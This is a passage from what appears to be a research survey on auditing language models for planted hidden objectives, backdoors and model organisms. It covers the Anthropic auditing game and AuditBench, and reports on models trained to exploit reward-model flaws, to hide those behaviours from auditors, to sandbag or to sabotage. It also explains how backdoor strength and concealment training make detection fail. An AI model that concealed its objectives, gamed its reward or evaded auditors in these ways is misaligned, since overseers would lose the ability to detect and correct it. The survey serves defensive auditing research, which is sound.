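The observer also can't pick the best-fitting target and then test it as if it were the only candidate. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, raise at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time on a clean predictor. Tests of neighboring targets overlap, so the false-alarm rate would rise less here, but the observer still has to set the threshold by running the whole procedure, including the choice of target, on clean walks.

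Locating the target can take much longer than noticing the push. If z starts 1,000 positions to the left of g, it moves right by an average of 2d per tick, so it reaches g after about 2,000 ticks when d = 0.25 and about 10,000 when d = 0.05. Until then, every target further to the right fits the data equally well.

All these figures assume that, without steering, z is equally likely to move up or down at each step. Many real quantities, such as temperatures, return toward an average by themselves. For these, a tester would have to estimate how z moves under both the suspected predictor and a clean one, then compare the two. This takes roughly twice as many steps from the suspected predictor, plus an equal number from the clean one.

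### Which detection curves exist

No one appears to have published a detection curve for an agency detector, which would show the share of planted optimizers flagged at each strength with the false-alarm rate held fixed. The nearest result comes from Xu and Rivera, whose classifiers distinguish language models trained on sparse signals from those trained on dense ones. They trained one classifier on models that were scored during fine-tuning on either one token per sequence or all of them. On a different set of math problems, it placed models scored on ten tokens between the two. This shows that a classifier's score can track an intermediate level absent from its training data, but not how many planted optimizers a detector would flag.

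The evidence is better for backdoors. Yang and colleagues compared their own results for two detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, with those in the papers that introduced them. Those papers reported that UNICORN caught 95 percent of backdoored classifiers and BTI-DBF caught 100 percent when attackers had altered 5 percent of the training images. When attackers had altered 0.1 percent, Yang and colleagues found rates of 54 and 72 percent. The comparison gives only two points per detector, from different experiments, and both detectors raised many false alarms on clean models.

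Yang and colleagues set the backdoors at 0.1 percent, the lowest rate that still made the trigger work most of the time. So a plant can be hard for a detector to notice and still do what its designer wanted.

They also improved detection of faint backdoors by suppressing the features that a classifier normally uses to recognize each class, which makes the trigger stand out more. At the 0.1 percent rate, this raised the share caught by a detector called MMBD from 82 to 92 percent and cut its false alarms from 14 to 4 percent. A similar method might help with inference networks, if testers could remove what ordinary inference contributes before looking for a search.

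Altering more of the training data doesn't always make a backdoor easier to detect. Yang and colleagues made a backdoor more selective by adding training images that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. This taught the classifier to respond to the trigger only in images from certain classes. It also doubled the number of altered images, yet the improved detector's success rate fell from 96 to 70 percent.

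*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that training a backdoor more aggressively can make it harder to detect. The study planted backdoors in text classifiers at three training intensities. Gentler and more aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than the usual intensity did in 12 of 18 settings. Two of the three detectors try to reconstruct the trigger by following gradients. Gentle training leaves a trigger that looks unconvincing even when the detector finds it, while aggressive training makes the classifier respond so narrowly that the gradients no longer lead to the trigger. A detector that catches a medium-strength optimizer may therefore miss a stronger one.

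Researchers have also planted traces in data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes hidden markers in documents and a score that indicates whether a language model was trained on those documents. The score rises steadily with the share of marked documents. Even when only 1 percent carry markers, the average score for large models exceeds the cutoff of 1.645. But if the average is barely above the cutoff, close to half of the individual trials may fall below it. To meet the chemists' definition, the average would have to be 1.645 SDs above the cutoff.

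Tests for whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in advance come closest to the full design. *CleanScore* (2026) reports planting an artificial advantage on public questions in real test results and counting how often the audit detected it. In one version with 100 source questions, the audit never detected an advantage of up to ten percentage points and detected a twenty-point advantage only 4 percent of the time, so a clean result would be almost no evidence against advantages of these sizes.

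*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) gives a general rule that detectability depends on αρ√m, where α is the contaminated share, ρ is the strength of the signal and m is the sample size. As with d√n in the random walk, halving the share quadruples the sample needed. But a formula based on a normal approximation gave sample sizes only 54 to 86 percent as large as the audits needed. Simulating the complete test worked better, and experimenters with planted networks would be wise to do the same.

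Reports can also leave out the part of the curve where detection fails. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tests whether language models notice when researchers add a concept to their activations. The main results for the largest Llama model cover injection strengths of 7 to 10. An appendix covers strengths of 3 to 6, which the main analysis excluded because the model noticed fewer than 25 percent of injections even at the best layer. Excluding them makes sense for studying what the model does when it notices, but estimating a limit of detection requires those weak cases.

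### How many plants are enough

Suppose a detector catches all n planted optimizers in a test. If its true sensitivity is p and the plants are independent, the chance of this is pⁿ, a special case that *Routes to improving the reliability of low level DNA analysis* uses for repeated DNA tests. Setting pⁿ to 0.05 gives the 95 percent lower bound on sensitivity:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

Any lower sensitivity would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty. A single miss lowers the bound noticeably.

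| Independent plants | Lower bound if all caught | Lower bound if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 81% | 70% |
| 56 | 95% | 92% |
| 93 | 97% | 95% |

Raising the lower bound on the detection rate above 95 percent takes 59 independent plants, all caught, which is close to the 60 replicates that Armbruster and Pry recommend for establishing a limit. These plants must all have the strength in question, because catching strong plants doesn't help to establish the limit for weak ones. Testing five strengths this way would take about 300 networks. Fitting a curve across strengths requires fewer networks at each one because it pools the results, but the estimated strength at which 95 percent of plants are caught then depends partly on the curve shape that the experimenters assumed. *Development and Validation of an RT-Droplet Digital PCR Assay* describes a useful way to reduce the number of tests,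 with three tests per level in a coarse series to find roughly where detection fails, then 25 tests at each of seven closely spaced levels. Even with 25 tests, 24 positives give an observed rate of 96 percent but a lower bound of only 82 percent.

Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes many clean networks. If a detector flags none of ten clean networks, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that upper bound below 5 percent takes 59 clean networks with no false alarms.

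The formula fails when the plants are not independent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with only 14 distinct hidden behaviors. They planted each behavior with two training methods, then trained each resulting model in two ways to conceal the behavior. If an auditor caught all 56, the formula would give a bound of 95 percent. But if the four versions of a behavior are always caught or missed together, there are only 14 independent cases, and the bound is 81 percent.

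The effective number of independent cases is probably between 14 and 56. A standard approximation for groups of k related cases with correlation r divides the total number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)r. With k = 4 and r = 0.5, 56 models count as about 22, and the bound is 87 percent. If the auditor catches everything, though, r can't be estimated from the results. All 56 models also started from the same language model, so even the 14 behaviors may amount to fewer than 14 independent cases.

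Running a detector repeatedly on the same networks doesn't add independent plants either. Yang and colleagues trained ten classifiers with each backdoor and ran every detector five times on each classifier, which gave 50 trials per detector for each backdoor. Fifty independent successes would put the lower bound on the detection rate at 94 percent, but success on ten classifiers puts it at only 74 percent. The repeated runs show how much a detector's result depends on its random starting point, but not how well the detector would work on another classifier.

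Attempts to plant a weak optimizer may also fail. If experimenters try to plant a two-move search and the network learns no search, a detector that reports nothing is correct, but a plot of detection against intended strength would count this as a miss. Discarding every doubtful network would bring back the bias toward easy cases seen in Crayton's trained networks. It is better to measure what each network does and plot detection against that measurement. Sheshadri and colleagues scored every model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behavior and recorded how often the behavior appeared. For a planted search, the equivalent would be to disable it and measure how much the network's answers change.

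## How well did auditors find objectives planted in language models?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model to pursue it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues call this an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The auditors have to identify the objective, which is more than detecting whether the model has one.

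### An objective of pleasing the reward model

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate some of the chatbot's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

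Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on more than half a million documents, written by another model, about a fictional Oxford study of these flaws. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90 percent, compared with 42 percent for the original. But it exploited the flaws barely more than the original did.

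The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first by having it imitate example answers and then by reinforcement learning. They removed examples in which any of the other five flaws could have come up, and left those five out of the reward. The table gives the share of opportunities in which the model exploited a flaw.

| Stage of training | 47 reinforced flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
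|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-out flaws matter most because a model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to pick up five more. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that nothing connects chocolate in recipes with the other behaviors except that reward models supposedly rate them all highly.

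Marks and colleagues checked this in two further ways. First, they gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw in reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks, and tested whether the model exploited that flaw when asked about a different article. Because a merely suggestible model might also do this, they tried articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians, and measured the difference. It was close to zero before the model learned to exploit flaws and rose during that training. Second, they left out the documents about reward models but kept the rest of the training, and the resulting models exploited flaws much less. The model's tendency to exploit new flaws therefore depended on what it had learned about reward models.

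At first the model often explained all this when asked, so the researchers also penalized answers that mentioned the flaws. On new questions designed to draw out the secret, the share of answers that discussed it fell from 39 to 3 percent.

### Three wins and a loss

To win, a team had to explain the model's habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, which was one of the five held-out flaws. The team had to attribute this habit to flaws in reward models and list more than 90 percent of the 52 flaws.

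| Team | Access | Result | Hours to breakthrough | Total researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Won | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Won | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Won | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Lost | over 14 | over 70 |

The teams' breakthrough was discovering that the model had information about the flaws. They could then read the full list in the documents or ask the model about the Oxford study.

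A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most. One member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the most active features. After almost 200, he found one whose texts discussed flaws in reward models. Team 2 listed the model's strange behaviors, put several of them into one prompt, and found a similar feature among the ten most active.

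Team 3 started the model's replies with words suggesting that it had something to hide, then read hundreds of continuations, which repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before the team could search the data for those terms, it found one of the documents by searching for two fictional names. The search worked because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing names. Marks and colleagues think the team would have won without this coincidence.

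Team 4 sometimes came close to finding the planted objective. For example, it noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But it identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors, and without the training data it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each of them directly.

Three wins out of four overstates the evidence. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organizers split after one member solved the game in 90 minutes. Team 4 lacked the data, but its researchers also came from outside Anthropic, so the effects of access and experience can't be separated. A researcher who tried a prototype beforehand, with the same access as Teams 1 and 2, failed after nine hours. The winners also had an unusual advantage, because about one text in 10,000 in the pretraining data they received explained the model's behavior. An unplanned objective might leave no such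 explanation.

### Eight techniques in hindsight

Marks and colleagues then studied eight techniques, this time knowing the planted objective. Two of the techniques search the training data. Keyword search worked only for someone who already had a good idea of what to look for. Semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, did better. With Team 1's sentence as the query, it ranked one of the incriminating documents 20th.

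This weakens the case for sparse autoencoders, because semantic search doesn't use the audited model at all. Team 1's feature may have responded to any text about misbehaving AI, without reflecting hidden knowledge. But the features also worked where the search failed. Searching the data for an omelette recipe with chocolate returns other recipes, whereas features about reward-model flaws are active alongside those about cooking while the model writes such a recipe.

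The two conversational techniques exploited gaps in the concealment training. When the researchers wrote a suggestive opening for the model's reply, 11 percent of the continuations mentioned reward models or the feedback training, although the model had been trained to resist this. When they had the model write in voices other than the assistant's, its imitations of a user revealed the flaws in 1.2 percent of conversations, and its third-person descriptions of the assistant revealed them in 11.4 percent of attempts. But the model also revealed the flaws in 2.4 percent of texts it wrote from an empty prompt, so some of these successes may only result from its recent training on documents about the flaws.

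The remaining four techniques use the model's activations. The first is Team 1's method of reading the features that a prompt activates. The second examines the features active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Only 83 features were active on more than 90 percent of these markers, and two of them concerned reward-model flaws, but the researchers thought of this technique after seeing one of those features there. The third strengthens or weakens features to see which ones cause a behavior. It found the right features when the changes were large, but often with the wrong sign, so that strengthening a feature about flaws made the model less likely to exploit them. The fourth adds random noise to the activations, which revealed the secret less than 1 percent of the time.

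It is hard to know how much these techniques would help an auditor who doesn't know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game about models that deliberately underperform. Several techniques looked promising after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but the paper says this is not strong evidence that they would have worked during the game. It also does not estimate detection rates, because a single team examined only ten models and a blind test can't be repeated with people who know the answers.

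### A model that kept the secret better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents but simpler training, which taught the model to prefer whichever of two answers exploited more flaws. The behavior again spread to five held-out flaws. It spread less well when they trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers. The training method can therefore affect whether a model learns an objective or a collection of habits.

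After concealment training, techniques that had the model respond in other personas almost never revealed the planted objective. So the 11.4 percent in the original study partly reflects how poorly that model concealed its objective.

The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that someone else had trained on ordinary Llama. They looked at the 20 features most active on the marker for the assistant's turn. One was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether it was quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending a film, and also on the documents about the flaws. But in ordinary Llama this feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who knew only its usual meaning might well have ignored it. The researchers ran no auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

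### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Testing a technique on a single model can show that it worked once, but not how often it works. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic built to carry out audits on their own. Unlike people, these agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer.

AuditBench measures auditors' success rates on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors among them, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents that described the behavior in a fictional AI model, whose name the trained model then used as its own. The milder of two kinds of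 concealment training taught the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behavior, while the stronger kind also penalized answers that did.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could talk to the model being audited and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each tool set's result across all 56 models is based on 896 audits.

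| Additional tool | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Many messages written in the user's voice | 53.2% |
| Many replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between training recipes. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits of document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and in 82.6 percent with the stronger kind. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent and each of the four groups contains 14 models, so it averaged only about 31 percent on models trained from demonstrations. It probably did better on document-trained models because continuing raw text resembles how they learned about their behavior.

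Tools that read or changed activations were less successful. With milder concealment, they raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but changed the rate on demonstration-trained models by less than one percentage point. With stronger concealment, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained models. In the hardest group, demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

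Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models. All 12 had the milder concealment, so the adjustments may have raised the scores for the half of the models with that concealment. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because six of the 12 had learned from demonstrations, and the tools that used activations barely helped on models trained that way.

Some tools helped the agent find particular behaviors much more often. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits through conversation, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 audits. None of the tools that used activations helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent had this model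 write in the user's voice, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits.

### Evidence the agent didn't use

Some tools surfaced good evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the agent often did not use its tools. In two-thirds of the audits where it could request continuations of raw text one at a time, it never did. The version of the tool in the table had a second model write many varied prompts at once. On document-trained behaviors that the agent found reliably with this version, it succeeded only about 15 percent of the time with the simpler one. Both versions use the same method, so most of the difference comes from how much the agent used it.

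Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, the agent found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 through conversation alone. But its success on a model that cared strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 audits to 37. When the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The attempt to make models more honest was worse, because they often falsely confessed to misbehavior and the agent then investigated the confessions.

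In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

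The gap affects how to score any detector whose output needs interpretation. Suppose a tool produces useful evidence for 80 percent of planted models, but the agent recognizes that evidence in only 40 percent of those cases. If the agent relies entirely on the tool, it succeeds in 32 percent of audits, less than it achieved through conversation alone. The tool's score of 80 percent would be misleading, especially if the judge who called the evidence useful already knew the answer.

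### Checking the plants, and later detectors

Some of the first AuditBench models would finish an answer and then write the user's next message as well. Sheshadri and colleagues found this defect in 20.3 percent of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost always in models with the stronger concealment training. They traced it to the data for that training, where 11.2 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of an answer. They retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Without this correction, a detector could have used the defect alone to tell models with planted objectives from clean ones.

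Another problem is that a model may hardly show the behavior planted in it, so an auditor who found nothing would be partly right. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore kept seven of the AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B that showed their planted behavior clearly, by criteria fixed in advance.

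Their own detector trains a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behavior and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should need less training than one that doesn't. They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from matched controls. Training 5 percent of the weights did distinguish them, but training too many weights removed the difference because the controls also learned the behavior.

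The method also separated the seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples showed only related behaviors, not the hidden ones themselves. That comparison is weaker because the ordinary model lacks both the behavior and the concealment training. A better control would have the same concealment training but a different behavior. The auditor needs to suspect the right behavior, but not the situation that triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

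*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains language models to report behaviors they have learned. It reports higher success on AuditBench than any previous tool, and 50 of the 56 models described their planted behavior at least some of the time. But "at least some of the time" could mean one answer in many, which would help an auditor only if the correct answer stood out from the wrong ones.

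We can also learn little about false alarms from AuditBench's success rates. The agent has to submit ten guesses, so it can't conclude that a model has no planted behavior, and a broad set of guesses may sometimes include the right behavior by luck. We could estimate how often this happens by running the agent on Llama without any planted behavior and counting how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviors.

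Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a test that included clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two clean ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two clean models are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

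### A habit, a goal or a search?

None of these studies shows that a model with a planted objective contains an optimizer. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones. They do not require the model to represent the objective internally, let alone search for ways to achieve it.

Their model seems to have more than a set of habits. It exploited flaws it had only just read about, and features about flaws were active on nearly every assistant marker and influenced its answers. But it could do this by following a simple rule, which is to recall a flaw that applies to the current answer and exploit it. Such a rule produces one answer without comparing it with others, so it is more like a thermostat than a search.

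Experimenters could test this by making flaws conflict. Suppose the model reads that reward models add 3 points for chocolate but subtract 5 if a recipe has more than eight ingredients. It then has to improve a recipe that already has eight. A rule that handles each flaw separately might add chocolate and lose 2 points. A network that compares whole recipes would replace an ingredient with chocolate and gain 3. A fixed rule might also handle this case, so the experimenters would need many unfamiliar combinations. If the model usually chose well, they could look inside it for the comparison.

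Most AuditBench behaviors, such as flattering users or growing more cheerful, need no search because a model can do them by habit. Even the model whose supposed goal is to make users attached to it may have learned only what affectionate messages look like. A search detector that found nothing new in any of the 56 models could therefore be correct, so AuditBench can't measure the detector's sensitivity. The models could still reveal one kind of false alarm, because a detector that flagged the flattering model but not the original Llama would probably be reacting to the additional training.

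The model that exploits reward-model flaws is more useful for testing goal detectors, particularly when compared with the version that Marks and colleagues trained without the documents. Both were trained to exploit the same 47 flaws, but only the first had learned the facts that connect them. A detector that responds equally to both is probably detecting the habits rather than an objective behind them.

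The most successful tools in AuditBench would be of little use on an inference network, because they rely on getting a model to write text in an unfamiliar format, and an inference network returns probabilities. Auditors could still read the network's activations. They could also use Kane and colleagues' method, training a few of the network's weights on forecasts that steer toward a suspected target and comparing its progress with that of a clean predictor. The closest evidence in AuditBench therefore comes from the tools that used activations, which helped on only one of the four groups of models.

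## How far do planted models resemble models that acquired a trait in ordinary training?

In AuditBench, auditors found the same hidden behaviors much more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on demonstrations. Any detector's score on planted models is therefore in doubt, because the detector may be responding to a trace that planting leaves and ordinary training doesn't, rather than to the trait. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many models with a planted trait, which researchers call "model organisms", carry such traces.

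### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 model organisms built from language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

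Their method needs the model from before fine-tuning as well as the model from after it.

1. Give both models the same 10,000 passages of random web text, and record the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all passages.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token. The tokens it produces show roughly what the difference means.
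4. Add a scaled-up copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, step 3 produced words such as "culinary". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a cake recipe.

Averaging the changes across passages makes the trace visible. Suppose fine-tuning changes two activations by (2, 5) on one passage and by (2, −5) on another. The average change is (2, 0), because the part that depends on the passage cancels and the constant part remains. Averaging over 10,000 independent passages shrinks the varying part by a factor of 100, so a constant shift a twentieth as large as the typical variation between passages would be five standard errors from zero.

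An agent built on GPT-5 received the results of steps 3 and 4 and could send five prompts to both models. It named the broad aim of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without these results named the aim for only 39 percent, though it could send 50 prompts. The broad aim was fairly easy to name, since naming the topic of baking was enough for "false facts about baking". The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, for 30 percent of the organisms.

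Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by leaning toward cake all the time. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's shift along the average difference δ and left the rest of its activations alone:

h_new = h_tuned − δ · [δ·(h_tuned − h_original)] / |δ|².

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction disrupted it.

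Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so an optimizer that arose in broad training probably wouldn't leave one either. The method would also be hard to apply to a newly trained inference network, because there may be no clean earlier version to subtract.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace, even at one unrelated text for every ten documents. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 points, the score for naming the broad topic. But some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

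### One trait planted in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same traits by different methods and compared how easily interpretability tools found them. The current version of the study has 61 models, up from 54 in the first, plus 96 "students" trained to imitate planted models. All are small OLMo or Gemma language models with about a billion weights each. Each has one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about cakes as true, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

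Three of the training methods add a separate stage at the end. One trains the model to imitate transcripts that show the quirk, another trains it on documents that describe the quirk, and the third uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The researchers used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, producing six versions. For the seventh, they put the quirk into the preference training that is already part of OLMo's development. According to a forum summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, quirk examples made up less than 2.5 percent of that training set. This version most closely resembles a model whose developer introduced a trait by accident.

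A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within six percentage points of the seventh version's.

They then compared four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds activation differences, much as in step 4 above. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into word probabilities, while the Jacobian lens first corrects for how later layers would transform them. The table shows how often an investigator that didn't know the quirk identified it with the oracle's help.

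| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk mixed into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a planted model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given a separate DPO stage | 6.0% |
| Imitating a model with the quirk in its original preference training | 4.8% |

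The method of planting can make a large difference even when the models show the behavior equally often. For every quirk, mixing it into the original preference training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for both the oracle and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

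Unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons using the oracle, the unrelated data lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally common in the versions they compared.

They advise testing a tool on models made in many ways, including students of DPO-trained models. They also advise matching the models on how often they show their traits, and reporting those rates. They add that no single model's result means much by itself. But a quirk can be hard to find even in an unrealistic model. The students also learned their quirks in a narrow final stage of training, which is not how a trait would usually arise in a deployed model.

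### Damage elsewhere in the model

Planting a trait can also harm unrelated abilities. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of three collections of model organisms, including AuditBench. Most of the organisms did well on a standard test of knowledge, but many followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. None stayed close to its original model on every measure.

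Some AuditBench models also repeated their training material. The documents used to plant their behaviors described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained models based on Qwen, and 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of those completions, 41 percent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of that 41 percent also described the model's hidden behavior as an established fact.

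Together, these figures imply that about 3 percent of completions revealed the behavior for no reason. If completions were independent, an auditor who read 100 of them would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one such leak. This may help explain why continuing raw text worked so well on document-trained models in AuditBench. However, AuditBench's main results came from Llama models, whose leak rate could be different.

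The note drew several objections. In one Qwen model, the share of answers with properly formatted reasoning had fallen from 100 to 56 percent, but an AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning. Another critic argued that the losses of knowledge were small and that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or funny to follow some instructions less well. The critic still agreed with the part of the complaint that matters most for detectors, that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for demanding tests of auditors.

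Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) examined whether this kind of damage is related to what interpretability tools find. In 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So damage doesn't always make a planted trait easier to find, and it may have made these quirks harder to find with the logit lens.

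They then planted biases in medical models and audited 163 of them. The audits revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability. All of these results are correlations, and the training method could have affected both the damage to the models and the tool's success.

Wang and colleagues also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which seems to contradict the advice from Minder and colleagues. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made it easier to tell the planted model's written reasoning from the original's. With one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of the planted model's reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5 percent of the original's. The medical models had almost no readable activation trace even without mixing, so there was almost nothing for mixing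 to remove. Experimenters should probably check which signs of planting a model shows before choosing a remedy.

### Three reasons to build a model organism

How much these marks matter depends on why someone built the model.

A worst-case organism is a model designed to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle. For example, researchers may train a model to hide an ability until it receives a password, then test whether other methods can bring out the ability. A method that works on a case harder than any real one should also work on real ones.

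A natural organism comes from a realistic training process and shows that a problem can arise in such training. One example is a model that becomes harmful in many areas after fine-tuning on bad advice in one. Researchers make a constructed organism by using whatever method works to give a model a trait, so that they can study how a system with that trait behaves.

Testing a detector requires worst-case planted optimizers, meaning ones at least as hard to find as the unplanned optimizers people worry about. Many planted optimizers are probably easier to find. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a project to build deceptive models and test detectors on them. The project's organizer writes that the models were too toy-like to expect the results to transfer to powerful AI.

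Arcadia Alignment distinguishes an organism's severity, meaning how strongly and reliably it shows the trait, from its realism. Greater severity can make an organism easier to detect. On the random walk, for example, a strong push toward the target is easier to catch than a weak one. Experimenters who want a worst case for a detector should therefore plant weak optimizers that leave few traces.

### What a mouse can stand for

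Biologists face a similar problem when they study mice to learn about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli's influential view that it matters which other species an organism can stand for and which of their features it can represent. Shared ancestry often supports the comparison because related species inherit similar genes and mechanisms, but different environments can weaken it.

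Two models fine-tuned from the same Llama model start with identical weights, which gives them something like shared ancestry and a closer relationship than any mouse has to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what artificial networks can represent, partly because they share no evolutionary history with animals. That objection is about using networks to study minds and behavior in living things, and it is much weaker when one network represents another.

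Even in otherwise similar networks, an optimizer planted by fine-tuning could work differently from one that arose earlier in training. Medical researchers often choose animals that show the right symptoms, even if the cause differs from the human one. Such animals may be good enough for testing a drug that relieves the symptoms, but not for testing a method that looks for the cause. The models from Szablewski and colleagues have the same problem, since models matched on how often they showed a quirk still differed in how easy the quirk was to find inside them.

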